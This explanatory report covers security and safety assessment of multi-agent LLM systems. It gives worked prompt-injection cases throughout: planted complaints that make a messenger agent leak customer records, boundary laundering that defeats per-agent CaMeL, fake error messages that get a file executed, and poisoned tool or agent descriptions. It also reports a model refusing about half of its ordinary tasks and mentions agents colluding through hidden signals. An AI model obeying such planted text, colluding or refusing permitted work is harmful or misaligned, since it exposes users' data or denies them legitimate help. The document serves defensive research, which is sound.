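# Safety and security assessment of multi-agent LLM systems after component and performance testing

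## What do component and performance tests show about a multi-agent LLM system?

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared data or delegated tasks. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop, with instructions and tools, so that it can take several steps towards a task. A tool is a function the agent can call to read something or to act, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. In one common layout, an orchestrator takes the user's request and hands parts of it to specialised agents. Some systems add a shared memory that several agents read from and write to. An agent boundary is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

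Before release, developers test the parts of a multi-agent LLM system and measure how well the whole system does its work. Neither kind of test establishes whether the system is secure or safe. A system is secure if it keeps its protected properties when someone is trying to break them. A protected property is a stated condition that must hold, such as "customer records never leave the company". A system is safe if it avoids serious harm, including when nobody is attacking it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, makes much the same distinction. It adds that security and safety both depend partly on how models, orchestrators, tools and data interact, so checking the model alone cannot establish either.

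Much of the security problem comes from untrusted data, which is content that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in this content, and a model that reads it may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction.

### A company assistant with four agents

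A company might give its staff an assistant made up of four agents. An orchestrator takes staff requests, a reader opens web pages and incoming email, a records agent queries and updates the customer database, and a messenger sends email. The agents keep notes on open cases in a shared memory.

Web pages and incoming mail are obvious sources of untrusted data. The customer database is easier to overlook because it belongs to the company, but customers write some of its fields, such as complaint descriptions. Only the orchestrator receives messages directly from staff. The other three agents treat the orchestrator's messages as their user's requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in systems where agents call other agents as tools.

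### What each kind of test establishes

A component test examines one agent, model, tool or filter on its own. For the records agent, a tester might load a practice database, ask for a customer's open complaints and check that the right rows come back. For the messenger, the tester checks that the requested text reaches the requested address. These tests catch ordinary bugs, and in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of how researchers validate agent systems, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) still consider them essential for parts whose output is stable for a given input. They also help diagnose failures. Guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), gives the example of a data leak, where testing the parts can show whether the data escapes during tool use or in the final output, and so which safeguard needs repair.

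Developers write many tests of this kind but very few that imitate an attacker. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these projects, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had security or safety tests, such as a check that a browser agent cannot open a forbidden domain. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The study records whether a test exists in the public code, so it cannot show how good the tests are or what developers test privately.

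A task-success score is the share of ordinary tasks that the whole system completes. For the company assistant, a tester would write several hundred staff requests and check afterwards whether the right email was sent or the right field changed. The score shows that the assistant is useful, but it counts a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file equally, as one failed task each. An action that nobody requested does not lower the score if the assistant also completes the requested one.

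Reliability scores also cover consistency, robustness and predictability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task five times and compute a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does a task that fails every time, because its result is equally repeatable. Four successes out of five give 0.36. To measure robustness, they rephrase the requests, inject tool faults and change data formats, then divide the success rate under each disturbance by the undisturbed rate, capping the result at 1. For predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with what happened. The overall score is the average of the three measures.

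A good result would be useful evidence that the company's assistant works consistently from day to day, copes with a slow database and gives some warning when it is likely to fail. This reliability is harder to achieve than rising benchmark scores suggest. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Their scheme scores safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They leave this score out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. They also exclude adversarial attacks from their scope, and they warn that an agent can score well on reliability and still behave unsafely.

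### A run that passes and leaks

Suppose a warehouse manager asks the assistant to email her this week's two complaints about damaged parcels, with the customers' details. The orchestrator requests them from the records agent, which returns both records in full, including the description each customer typed. One customer is an attacker, whose description contains an instruction to send a copy of everything to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the records to the messenger and asks it to email them to the manager. The messenger treats the whole message as its user's request, so it emails the records to both the manager and the outside address. The other customer's name, address and order history have now left the company, and the orchestrator truthfully reports that the manager's email is on its way.

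In this run, the records agent returned exactly the rows it was asked for, and the orchestrator chose the right agents in the right order. The messenger delivered the text to every address named in its incoming message, which is what its component test checks. The task counts as a success because the right email is in the manager's inbox. If the tester repeats the run five times with the same result, p and consistency are both 1. The leak also happens all five times, but it doesn't lower the reliability score.

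A check of the full trajectory, meaning every step and message between the request and the final answer, could have caught this, because the second email is in the log. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole trajectory for this kind of reason, and the separate safety score of Rabanser and colleagues draws on full records of a run. But someone must first have written down the rule that the second email breaks and put hostile text into the test database, and an ordinary test suite includes neither the rule nor the text.

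The run is invented, but the pattern has been observed in real tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an assistant much like this one and showed that agents which are secure alone can be insecure together. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that systems with the same task score can leak data at very different rates. It tested an orchestrator with a database agent and a notification agent, and placed hostile text in a part of the database that outsiders might be able to reach, for instance by submitting a complaint. Without an attack, the five models tested answered 92–100% of ordinary queries correctly, and three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 100% on databases of every size. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent private records to the attacker about once in every 9 to 20 runs, o4-mini did so once in 3,000 runs, and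 Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in that set-up. The task test was easy, with only five different queries, and all five models date from 2025, so the leak rates should not be applied to current models.

A multi-agent system can expose private data without an attacker, and a check of its final outputs can miss the exposure. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Across 1,000 scenarios and 4,979 runs, private data appeared in 27.2% of final outputs from multi-agent systems, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. When messages between agents and shared memory were also inspected, the exposure rate for multi-agent runs was 68.9%, which is 41.7 percentage points higher than the rate found from final outputs alone.

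In that figure, El Yagoubi and colleagues count a private field as exposed when it reaches an agent that does not need it, even if it never leaves the system. The models are of the GPT-4o generation. The result is strong evidence that agents over-share inside these systems, but only weak evidence of how often outsiders obtain the data.

### Where the assumptions of classical testing fail

Software engineers have long inferred the quality of a whole system from tests of its parts and of how those parts connect. Mirto and colleagues identify five assumptions behind that inference that hold less well for agent systems. They call these five problems mismatches, and the company assistant illustrates each one.

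| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What happens in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result. | The same request may go straight to the records agent on one run and through the reader on the next, so a single pass covers a single path. |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, plus a limited set of integration tests, support a claim about the whole. | The leak arises where the orchestrator's message becomes the messenger's request. Testing either agent alone leaves that point out. |
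| Specification | Requirements fit into explicit rules about inputs and outputs. | "Customer records never leave the company" needs an exception, because customers may ask for their own. Whether an email is acceptable depends on who wanted it and why. |
| Environment | Stable test data and stand-in services represent real conditions. | The test database holds tidy complaints. The live one holds whatever customers type. |
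| Temporal | A system that is correct at release stays correct. | A note left in shared memory in March can steer a request in June, and an update to the email tool can add abilities that nobody tested. |

Mirto and colleagues concede that little of this is new. Engineers of distributed software have dealt with unrepeatable behaviour for decades, and people who validate aircraft or industrial controllers are used to changing environments. The paper's authors consider three problems specific to agents, or at least much worse in them: nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions in advance, the parts communicate in natural language with no formal definition of what a message may contain, and memory makes behaviour depend on history. The second problem causes most of the harm in the warehouse manager's request. A conventional program would have passed the complaint text in a field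 marked as data, and the mail function could not have acted on any instructions in it.

Mirto and colleagues constructed an example set in a hospital. An agent supporting patients after surgery retrieves well-formed records, classifies symptoms with the required accuracy and writes fluent messages, so every component can pass its local tests. It then drafts medication advice from laboratory results that are 105 minutes old, although the policy allows at most 60 (a limit chosen for illustration), and does not alert the clinical staff. Like the leaking run, the example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

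Published research tends to produce the kinds of evidence that miss the problems in these examples. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records published between January 2019 and March 2026, kept 262 papers, and classified each by its main concern. Behaviour, mostly how well agents perform tasks, was the main concern of 105 papers. Another 61 focused on safety, including resistance to attack, 47 on multi-agent interaction, and 35 on regulation. Only 14 were mainly about whether a validation result stays true over time. Of the 47 multi-agent papers, 36 contributed benchmarks and none contributed an assurance case, which is a structured argument linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

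The map counts papers without grading their evidence, so the number of papers in a category doesn't show how good its studies or methods are. One reviewer did all the screening. The missing assurance cases also probably result partly from the filing rules, which put any paper centred on an assurance case under regulation, whatever kind of system it discussed. The broad ordering is more reliable because a second reviewer, who labelled the 262 papers independently, agreed on 86.3% of them and also put 47 under multi-agent work. The map suggests that there are many benchmarks for how well a group of agents performs, but few examples to follow when making a reasoned case that the group is safe to deploy.

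Even if the company assistant passes every component and performance test, several questions remain. Can text written by an outsider change what the agents do with their tools? Can the assistant cause serious harm when nobody is attacking it? Which attackers should a tester imitate, and with what access? How long do the answers stay valid as the model, the tools or the contents of the memory change?

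## Why can agents that are secure alone be insecure together?

Every agent handling the warehouse manager's request did what its component test required, but the assistant still leaked information. Computer security researchers met a version of this problem in the 1980s, in systems that held both secret and unclassified information. They hoped to verify these systems one component at a time. But under some sensible definitions of "secure", a system built from two secure components can be insecure.

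### An older result about connecting secure systems

In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) asked which security properties survive when systems that have them are connected. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had defined earlier in the decade, is a strict test for leaks. A system passes if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes the unclassified outputs, which means the secret inputs do not affect what an uncleared user sees.

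That definition works only for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Deducibility security extends it to systems that can behave differently on the same inputs. It requires that an uncleared user can never use what they observe to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote for a US Air Force laboratory, gives an example of two systems that each have this broader property but lose it when combined. System A receives secret inputs and also emits secret signals at arbitrary moments. At some point it announces "stop" and then reports publicly whether the total number of secret inputs and signals so far was odd or even. An uncleared user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the inputs, because A may have emitted one signal more or one fewer.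 System B behaves the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside. B is also secure by this definition.

When the two systems are connected, each system's secret signals become inputs to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every signal that passes between them adds one to both counts, so the two reports must match if no secret input comes from anywhere else. But if A receives one secret input from outside and the two systems exchange two signals, A has counted three events and reports "odd", while B has counted two and reports "even". The user then knows that someone entered secret information. The random signals hid the inputs only while nobody could compare the two systems' counts. One such comparison reveals very little, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

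The fix was a stronger property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a restrictive system must respond to an unclassified input in the same way whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. System B fails this condition because a secret input just before "stop" flips its report and leaves it no time to emit another signal. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system. Noninterference itself is preserved when there is no feedback between the connected systems, as McCullough conjectured and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved.

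These theorems do not apply directly to LLM agents. McCullough's systems had to stop secrets from reaching outsiders, whereas a group of agents must also stop outsiders' text from directing its actions. But we can still ask whether a group can resist an instruction planted in its data if each agent can do so alone.

### How CaMeL protects one agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Like several other architectural defences, CaMeL restricts what the agent can do after it has read something hostile. Many other defences train the model to ignore planted instructions, or mark untrusted text so that the model notices it, and both of these approaches depend on the model behaving as intended.

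The design divides an agent into two models and an interpreter, the software that runs the agent's program. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no text that an outsider could have written. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be emailed to a named colleague. The planning model writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary. The interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable, whose contents the planning model never receives. It then passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable. Before sending the email, the interpreter looks up where each part of it came from and checks the result against any security policies in force. If someone has planted an instruction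 in the notes, the quarantined model may follow it and write a strange summary, but it can't send that summary anywhere or add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, a term borrowed from conventional software security. An agent's control flow is its choice and order of tool calls. The agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and a tool's result may determine which one the program takes, but it can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write.

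Control-flow integrity does not protect the values that the plan uses. If the program looks up the colleague's email address in the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address without changing any step of the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as the attacks that CaMeL's policies are meant to stop. For example, a policy might block private data from being sent to anyone who lacks permission to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all such policies, partly because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. Their experiments therefore test only control-flow integrity.

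### Where untrusted text becomes an instruction

The demonstration uses an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send email and Slack messages. Each is a complete CaMeL agent, with GPT-5.2 as both its planning model and its quarantined model. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise all the job applicants' information and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

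The orchestrator's planning model writes a three-step program: get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and have the notification agent send the summary to Julie. The database agent's planning model writes a program with a single query. Neither planning model receives the query's results, so the attack does not change either program.

In its last step, the orchestrator's program joins "send this summary to Julie via Slack" to the contents of the summary variable, which still include the planted instruction after summarising. Until then, the interpreter had treated that text as untrusted data. The notification agent receives the combined text as a request from its user. Its planning model is allowed to read user requests, so it writes a two-step program that sends Julie the Slack message and emails the attacker.

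Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted status as it passes between agents. (Earlier work used the broader term control-flow hijacking for attacks that make a multi-agent system take actions its user never asked for.) The company assistant's leak followed the same route, but its agents had no special protection, whereas here every agent has control-flow integrity and the group still does not. Each agent's guarantee holds only if its user's instructions are trustworthy, and the orchestrator breaks that condition for the notification agent.

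Protecting the agents individually still stops some attacks. The OMNI-LEAK attack works only if the planted text makes the database agent itself run an extra query on a private table. That agent receives the text as a tool result, which its planning model cannot see. With CaMeL on each agent, the attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five failures could happen by chance even if the true success rate were 40%, so the database agent's design is better evidence of protection than the trials are.

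### The claim and its proof

A single demonstration could reflect one carelessly designed orchestrator, but Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general claim about systems in which the agents form a tree. The user talks to the agent at the top. Every other agent has exactly one parent, which calls it as a tool, and it treats that parent as its user. If such a system has at least two agents and any of its tools returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has that property individually.

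The proof needs what they call an expressivity assumption, which amounts to saying that the agents are flexible enough to be useful. It has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request will make the agent call that tool and report the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, some request will make the agent call one of them and then use its result in a call to the other. Child agents count as tools, and the two tools may be the same one called twice.

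The agent that holds the tool with untrusted results has a parent or a child, because the tree has at least two agents.

Suppose the agent has a child. By the second part of the assumption, some request will make the agent read the untrusted data and then give the child an instruction that depends on it. The child plans from its instructions, so its plan also depends on untrusted data, which breaks control-flow integrity for the system.

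Suppose instead that the agent has a parent. By the first part of the assumption, the parent can have the agent call the tool and report back. By the second part, applied to the parent, some request will make the parent call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the first report. In the company assistant, the orchestrator might have the records agent retrieve a customer's complaint, then paste the text into a new instruction to find the order it describes. The records agent's planning model does not receive the complaint during the first call, but receives it as part of its instructions in the second.

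The parent case needs only two agents, so removing the messenger from the company assistant would not restore the property. In the child case, the damage occurs before the child returns anything to its parent, so removing feedback would not help, even though it is enough to preserve noninterference in Zakinthinos and Lee's theorem.

The assumption seems mild for a general-purpose assistant, because an orchestrator that could never include one agent's answer in its request to another would be of little use. The assumption is less obviously true of a narrow system, such as one whose orchestrator can only choose from a fixed list of instructions. The claim does not cover systems where the assumption fails.

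### Separating instructions from data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, changes what a parent agent can send when it calls a child. Ordinarily the parent sends a single piece of text. In multi-CaMeL it sends a message for the child's planning model to read, along with a set of named variables that the planning model does not read. The child's program can fetch a variable while it runs and pass it to a tool or to the quarantined model.

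To email the warehouse manager, the orchestrator would tell the messenger to send the provided text to the manager and put the complaint records in a variable. The messenger's planning model writes the same program whatever the complaints contain. The attacker's sentence still reaches the manager's inbox, as an odd line in a customer's complaint, but nothing goes to the outside address.

The interpreter enforces two rules, because planning models can fail to follow this convention even when told to. First, a message to a child agent must not depend on any tool's output, which is enough for control-flow integrity. Second, when a variable passes between agents, the record of where its contents came from must pass with it. Each agent's interpreter can then apply the same security policies, so a ban on emailing private records still works after the records have passed through three agents.

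With both rules in place, replacing each call to a child with that child's own plan, from the top agent down, gives a single plan for the whole system that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The earlier proof no longer applies, because text that depends on untrusted data can reach a child's program but not its planning model.

### What multi-CaMeL gained and what it cost

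AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injection against single agents, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from it by dividing the tools in each setting among two to four specialised agents and putting an orchestrator in charge. For example, they divided the office tools among an email agent, a calendar agent and a file-storage agent. Pairing every ordinary task with every attack goal from the same setting gives 949 injected instances. They ran every instance with each of five models under three conditions: without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL.

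| Model | Attack success per injected instance: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Benign task success: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
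| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The average attack success rate across the models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with each agent protected and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, so most of the gain came from protecting the agents individually. The remaining 0.2% was nine successful attacks out of 4,745, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all nine used boundary laundering. Nine attacks on two older models are weak evidence of how much multi-CaMeL would add in practice, and the proof and worked demonstration support it better than the benchmark does.

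Zero successful attacks in 949 instances are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of the same kind, and attackers can try other kinds. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling it immune, because participants in large competitions who adapt their attacks to the target have beaten every frontier model included.

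The reduction in ordinary task performance is much easier to see. Moving from no CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lowered benign task success by 20.6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 53.7 for GPT-4.1. Fable 5's scores are low in every column partly because it refused about half of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with protecting each agent separately, as generally modest. That is fair for Fable 5, which lost one point, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than a third of the tasks they could still complete with separate protection.

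They also measured the loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. On the 112 tasks that could be completed, protecting each agent lowered the score by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The drop again varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% with no CaMeL to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 fell from 81.2% to 48.2%. Stronger models mostly lose less, though Fable 5 lost about 20 points here.

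Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its planning model wrote in advance. On AssetOpsBench, this sometimes led to errors that went undetected. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or date range returned data for a similar one, and its parent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

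One published run with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how planning without seeing the data can worsen the result of a task that still counts as completed. The user asked the system to send Dora and Eve feedback based on their websites. With CaMeL on each agent, the orchestrator pasted the web pages' text into its instructions to the Slack agent, which followed a planted request to send a link to a third person. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and both people received feedback, but the planning model had written that feedback into its program before any page was fetched. The feedback praised Dora's clean design and informative content, although her page contained only two short sentences and the planted instruction.

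### What the result leaves open

The claim is that some request always exists under which untrusted text reaches a planning model as an instruction. But users may rarely make such a request, and a planning model that receives the text may ignore it. The benchmark figures are consistent with this, since individually protected agents failed in well under 1% of instances. An assessor can use the claim to reject the argument that a system must be safe because each of its agents is, but not to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

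The claim and the guarantee also cover only trees of agents. Many real systems let agents talk to each other as equals, call one another in loops or share a memory. The proof doesn't cover the company assistant, because any of its four agents might read a shared note and act on it without being called by a parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest extending the approach by keeping instructions and data apart in every channel that can influence another agent's plan, but they leave the proof for later work.

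Even inside a tree, multi-CaMeL leaves an attacker some control. Suppose the company's plan for incoming complaints is to open a refund case if the complaint reports damage and to send an apology otherwise. A customer can get a refund case opened by falsely reporting that the parcel was damaged. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It does not violate control-flow integrity, because both branches were already in the plan. The possible harm depends on what the branches do, and an attacker could do more harm if one of them deletes an account.

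Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) define a stricter property that would rule this out. It is a form of noninterference for agents, under which a change in the untrusted input cannot alter the probabilities of the system's actions and outputs, except by stopping it from finishing. This applies the idea McCullough was working with to hostile text coming in instead of secrets going out. The property would also forbid much useful behaviour, such as treating complaints about damage differently from other complaints.

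Attackers can also change values within a valid plan. In the multi-CaMeL run above, the program took Dora's email address from her website and invited that address to the company's Slack. Anyone who controlled the page could have put their own address there. Preventing this requires a policy on who may be invited, which the experiments did not include.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the interpreter correctly tracks the origin of every value, but Garby and colleagues found that the current one can miss indirect dependence. A program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and has the same flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types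 and error handling make it hard to prove where information flows, and proposes a simpler, purpose-built language.

### Showing that interaction caused a failure

A failure in a multi-agent system does not always come from the interaction between agents. A single unprotected agent with access to both the customer database and email might also have obeyed the hostile complaint. The 12.9% success rate on MultiAgentDojo does not show whether dividing the tools among several agents made unprotected systems easier to attack, because Peters-Gill and colleagues compared MultiAgentDojo with the single-agent benchmark only on ordinary tasks.

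*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, distinguishes four roles that interaction can play in a failure. Each role calls for a different comparison.

An inherited failure stays much the same when the interaction is removed. Suppose the records agent deletes a customer's entry because a complaint contains an instruction to do so. The tester can run that agent alone with the same complaint, tools and permissions. If it deletes the entry just as often, the other three agents did not contribute to the failure, and the records agent is the one to repair.

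An amplified failure can also happen with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more damaging, wider in reach or longer lasting. Yang and colleagues cite NetSafe, a 2025 study, as evidence that the way agents are connected affects how far hostile influence spreads. The single-agent run is again the right comparison, but the tester now has to measure the size of the effect in both settings, not just check whether it occurs.

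A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that splits a hostile prompt into fragments that look harmless separately but do damage once the system brings them together. Its experiments test single fragments as well as the combination. This comparison is necessary because if one fragment does the damage by itself, combining them is not the cause.

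Structural failures involve properties that only a group can have, such as collusion or vote-rigging, so testing one agent alone cannot detect them. The tester has to keep the group and vary the relation between agents that is being tested. To test whether two agents are colluding through hidden signals in their messages, a tester could, for example, reword the messages to remove the signals while preserving the meaning, then check whether the agents still coordinate.

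The same leak can fall under different roles in different systems. When every agent runs CaMeL, boundary laundering is composition-induced, because a single CaMeL agent holding all the tools would never show the database text to its planning model. When no agent is protected, a similar leak may be inherited. A tester therefore needs to repeat the comparison after adding a defence.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compare individual CaMeL with multi-CaMeL on the same tasks, tools and attacks, so the comparison comes close to varying only the channel between agents. However, GPT-4.1 completed fewer ordinary tasks with multi-CaMeL, so some attacks could have failed because the system got stuck before reaching them. The records of individual runs help with this problem because they show the planted text entering an instruction in all nine successful attacks.

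Few published evaluations include the comparison they need. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, some of which studied more than one kind of effect. Of the 21 that examined a failure a single agent could also have, six included a single-agent run. The other 15 show that an attack works in a multi-agent system, but not whether the system made it worse. Of the 36 that examined an effect with no meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relation under study. The other 24 used a different control or had no clear comparison.

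AgentLeak is one of the six. Its single-agent figures show that the final outputs exposed less when agents were added. Without those figures, a reader could easily have assumed that adding agents made every kind of exposure worse.

It is also hard to vary a relation on its own, because changing the route a message takes often changes the message. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tasks that resemble an expense claim whose approval is false, though the agent that can request payment has no way to see this. In one experiment, they separated the route from the message by sending the claim along different routes through the system while keeping its final wording identical. Across 120 tasks and four models, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined in advance as at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

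In a second experiment, on 30 tasks, the agents along the route could rewrite the message. In the setting the paper plots, switching from one route to another cut GPT-5.4's rate of carrying out the unjustified action by 33.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 16.7. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 6.7 and left Nemotron 3 Super's unchanged. Ten of 27 comparisons now met the threshold for a large effect, but none met it in three of the four models.

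Zhu and colleagues did not design the first experiment to show that two routes are equivalent, so it doesn't prove that routes never matter. Still, the contrast suggests that an assessor who finds one layout safer than another should check what the agents did to the text before attributing the difference to the layout. For the company assistant, the assessor would save the exact message at each agent boundary and replay it to the messenger under each arrangement.

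A comparison also has to measure the same outcome in both systems. Zhu and colleagues gave two of the models, Nemotron and Llama, requests backed by invalid proof of approval, with a tool that checked the proof before acting. The models asked for the forbidden action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively, but the tool never carried it out. A tester who counted requests in one system and completed actions in the other could report a large effect of interaction where there was none.

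## How does an instruction planted in a tool or data source lead to a harmful action?

A planted instruction has no effect until a model reads it, and the agent that reads it often can't carry out the harmful action alone. In the company assistant, the records agent read the hostile complaint, but only the messenger could send email. The instruction had to reach the messenger from the records agent, and it could have been stored in shared memory in between.

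A planted instruction leads to a harmful action in up to five stages. An agent reads the text (entry), passes it or its effect to another agent (relay), and may save it for later (storage). An agent with more access or more powerful tools then works on the attacker's behalf (use of another agent's authority), and a tool carries out the harmful step (action). Yang and colleagues divide attacks similarly and note that an input that is safe at entry can become harmful later by gaining reach, persistence or authority. A record of every stage helps an assessor work out why an attack failed, for example because a filter blocked the instruction or because no agent opened the page that contained it.

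### Entry

Most untrusted text comes in through tools. Trail of Bits, a security firm, analyzed web browsers with built-in agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and treated each tool as a transfer of data between zones that warrant different levels of trust. An assessor can do the same for any multi-agent system by checking, for each tool, who could have written what it returns.

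| Entry point | Who may have written the text | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment there | The attacker has to wait for an agent to visit. |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The attacker chooses the recipient and the moment. |
| Documents | Anyone who wrote or edited the file | A colleague may have forwarded it, so it looks internal. |
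| Database fields | Customers, suppliers, junior staff | The company owns the database but did not write the words. |
| Retrieved passages | The author of anything in the searched collection | The text reaches the model only if the search step judges it relevant to a request. |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, or anyone whose data it returns | The text looks like machine output, which agents rarely question. |
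| Error messages | Whoever controls the page, file or service that "fails" | Agents try to fix errors, so a false one can prompt a new action. |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The model reads them before it chooses a tool, and they can change after approval. |
| Shared memory | Any agent that can write to it | The text can outlast the session that brought it in. |
| Agents' descriptions of themselves | Whoever registers the agent | They influence which agent receives the task and its data. |

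A tool's description can contain a planted instruction. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside server offer tools with a written description of each. The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call and when. The planning model in CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions, also reads them, so a hostile description would get past CaMeL before the task began.

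Agents' descriptions of themselves carry a similar risk in systems that let new agents join. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions planted in a malicious agent's description would lead the router, which assigns tasks to agents, to choose that agent. The attack success rate was at least 67.3% when the router read the descriptions, but nearly zero when it ignored them and ranked agents by their measured performance on test questions. The attacker needs to control a participating agent, or at least its description, so the result matters more for an open marketplace than for the company assistant's four fixed agents.

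To confirm that a planted instruction reached the model, an assessor needs the exact input the model received, including images and the tool descriptions loaded at the start. The original web page or database row isn't enough, because a filter may have removed the instruction or the search step may have returned a different passage.

### Relay between agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) gave an early demonstration of how text can get from an agent that reads files to one that runs programs. The attack disguises content, meaning what a page or file contains, as a status report. The orchestrator chooses the next agent using status reports (which the paper calls metadata) on whether a step worked, what went wrong and what remains to be done. Content and status reports both arrive as ordinary language, so a sentence inside a file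 can pass for a report about the file.

In the simplest version, a user asks to see a file that an attacker wrote. The attacker uses a false error message in the file to claim that the system must run the file as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent returns this text accurately. The orchestrator mistakes it for the agent's own explanation of a failed step and asks the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

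Computer scientists have called this a confused-deputy problem since 1988. The deputy is a program with authority that others lack, and it is confused when an outsider tricks it into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. Here the file-reading agent disobeys no one, but when it relays the attacker's text, the text gains the trust given to that agent's own reports.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent, which made five set-ups in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though only the two OpenAI models worked with Crew AI. They ran each combination of set-up and model 60 times, pairing each of three false error messages with each of two wordings of the user's request and repeating each pairing ten times.

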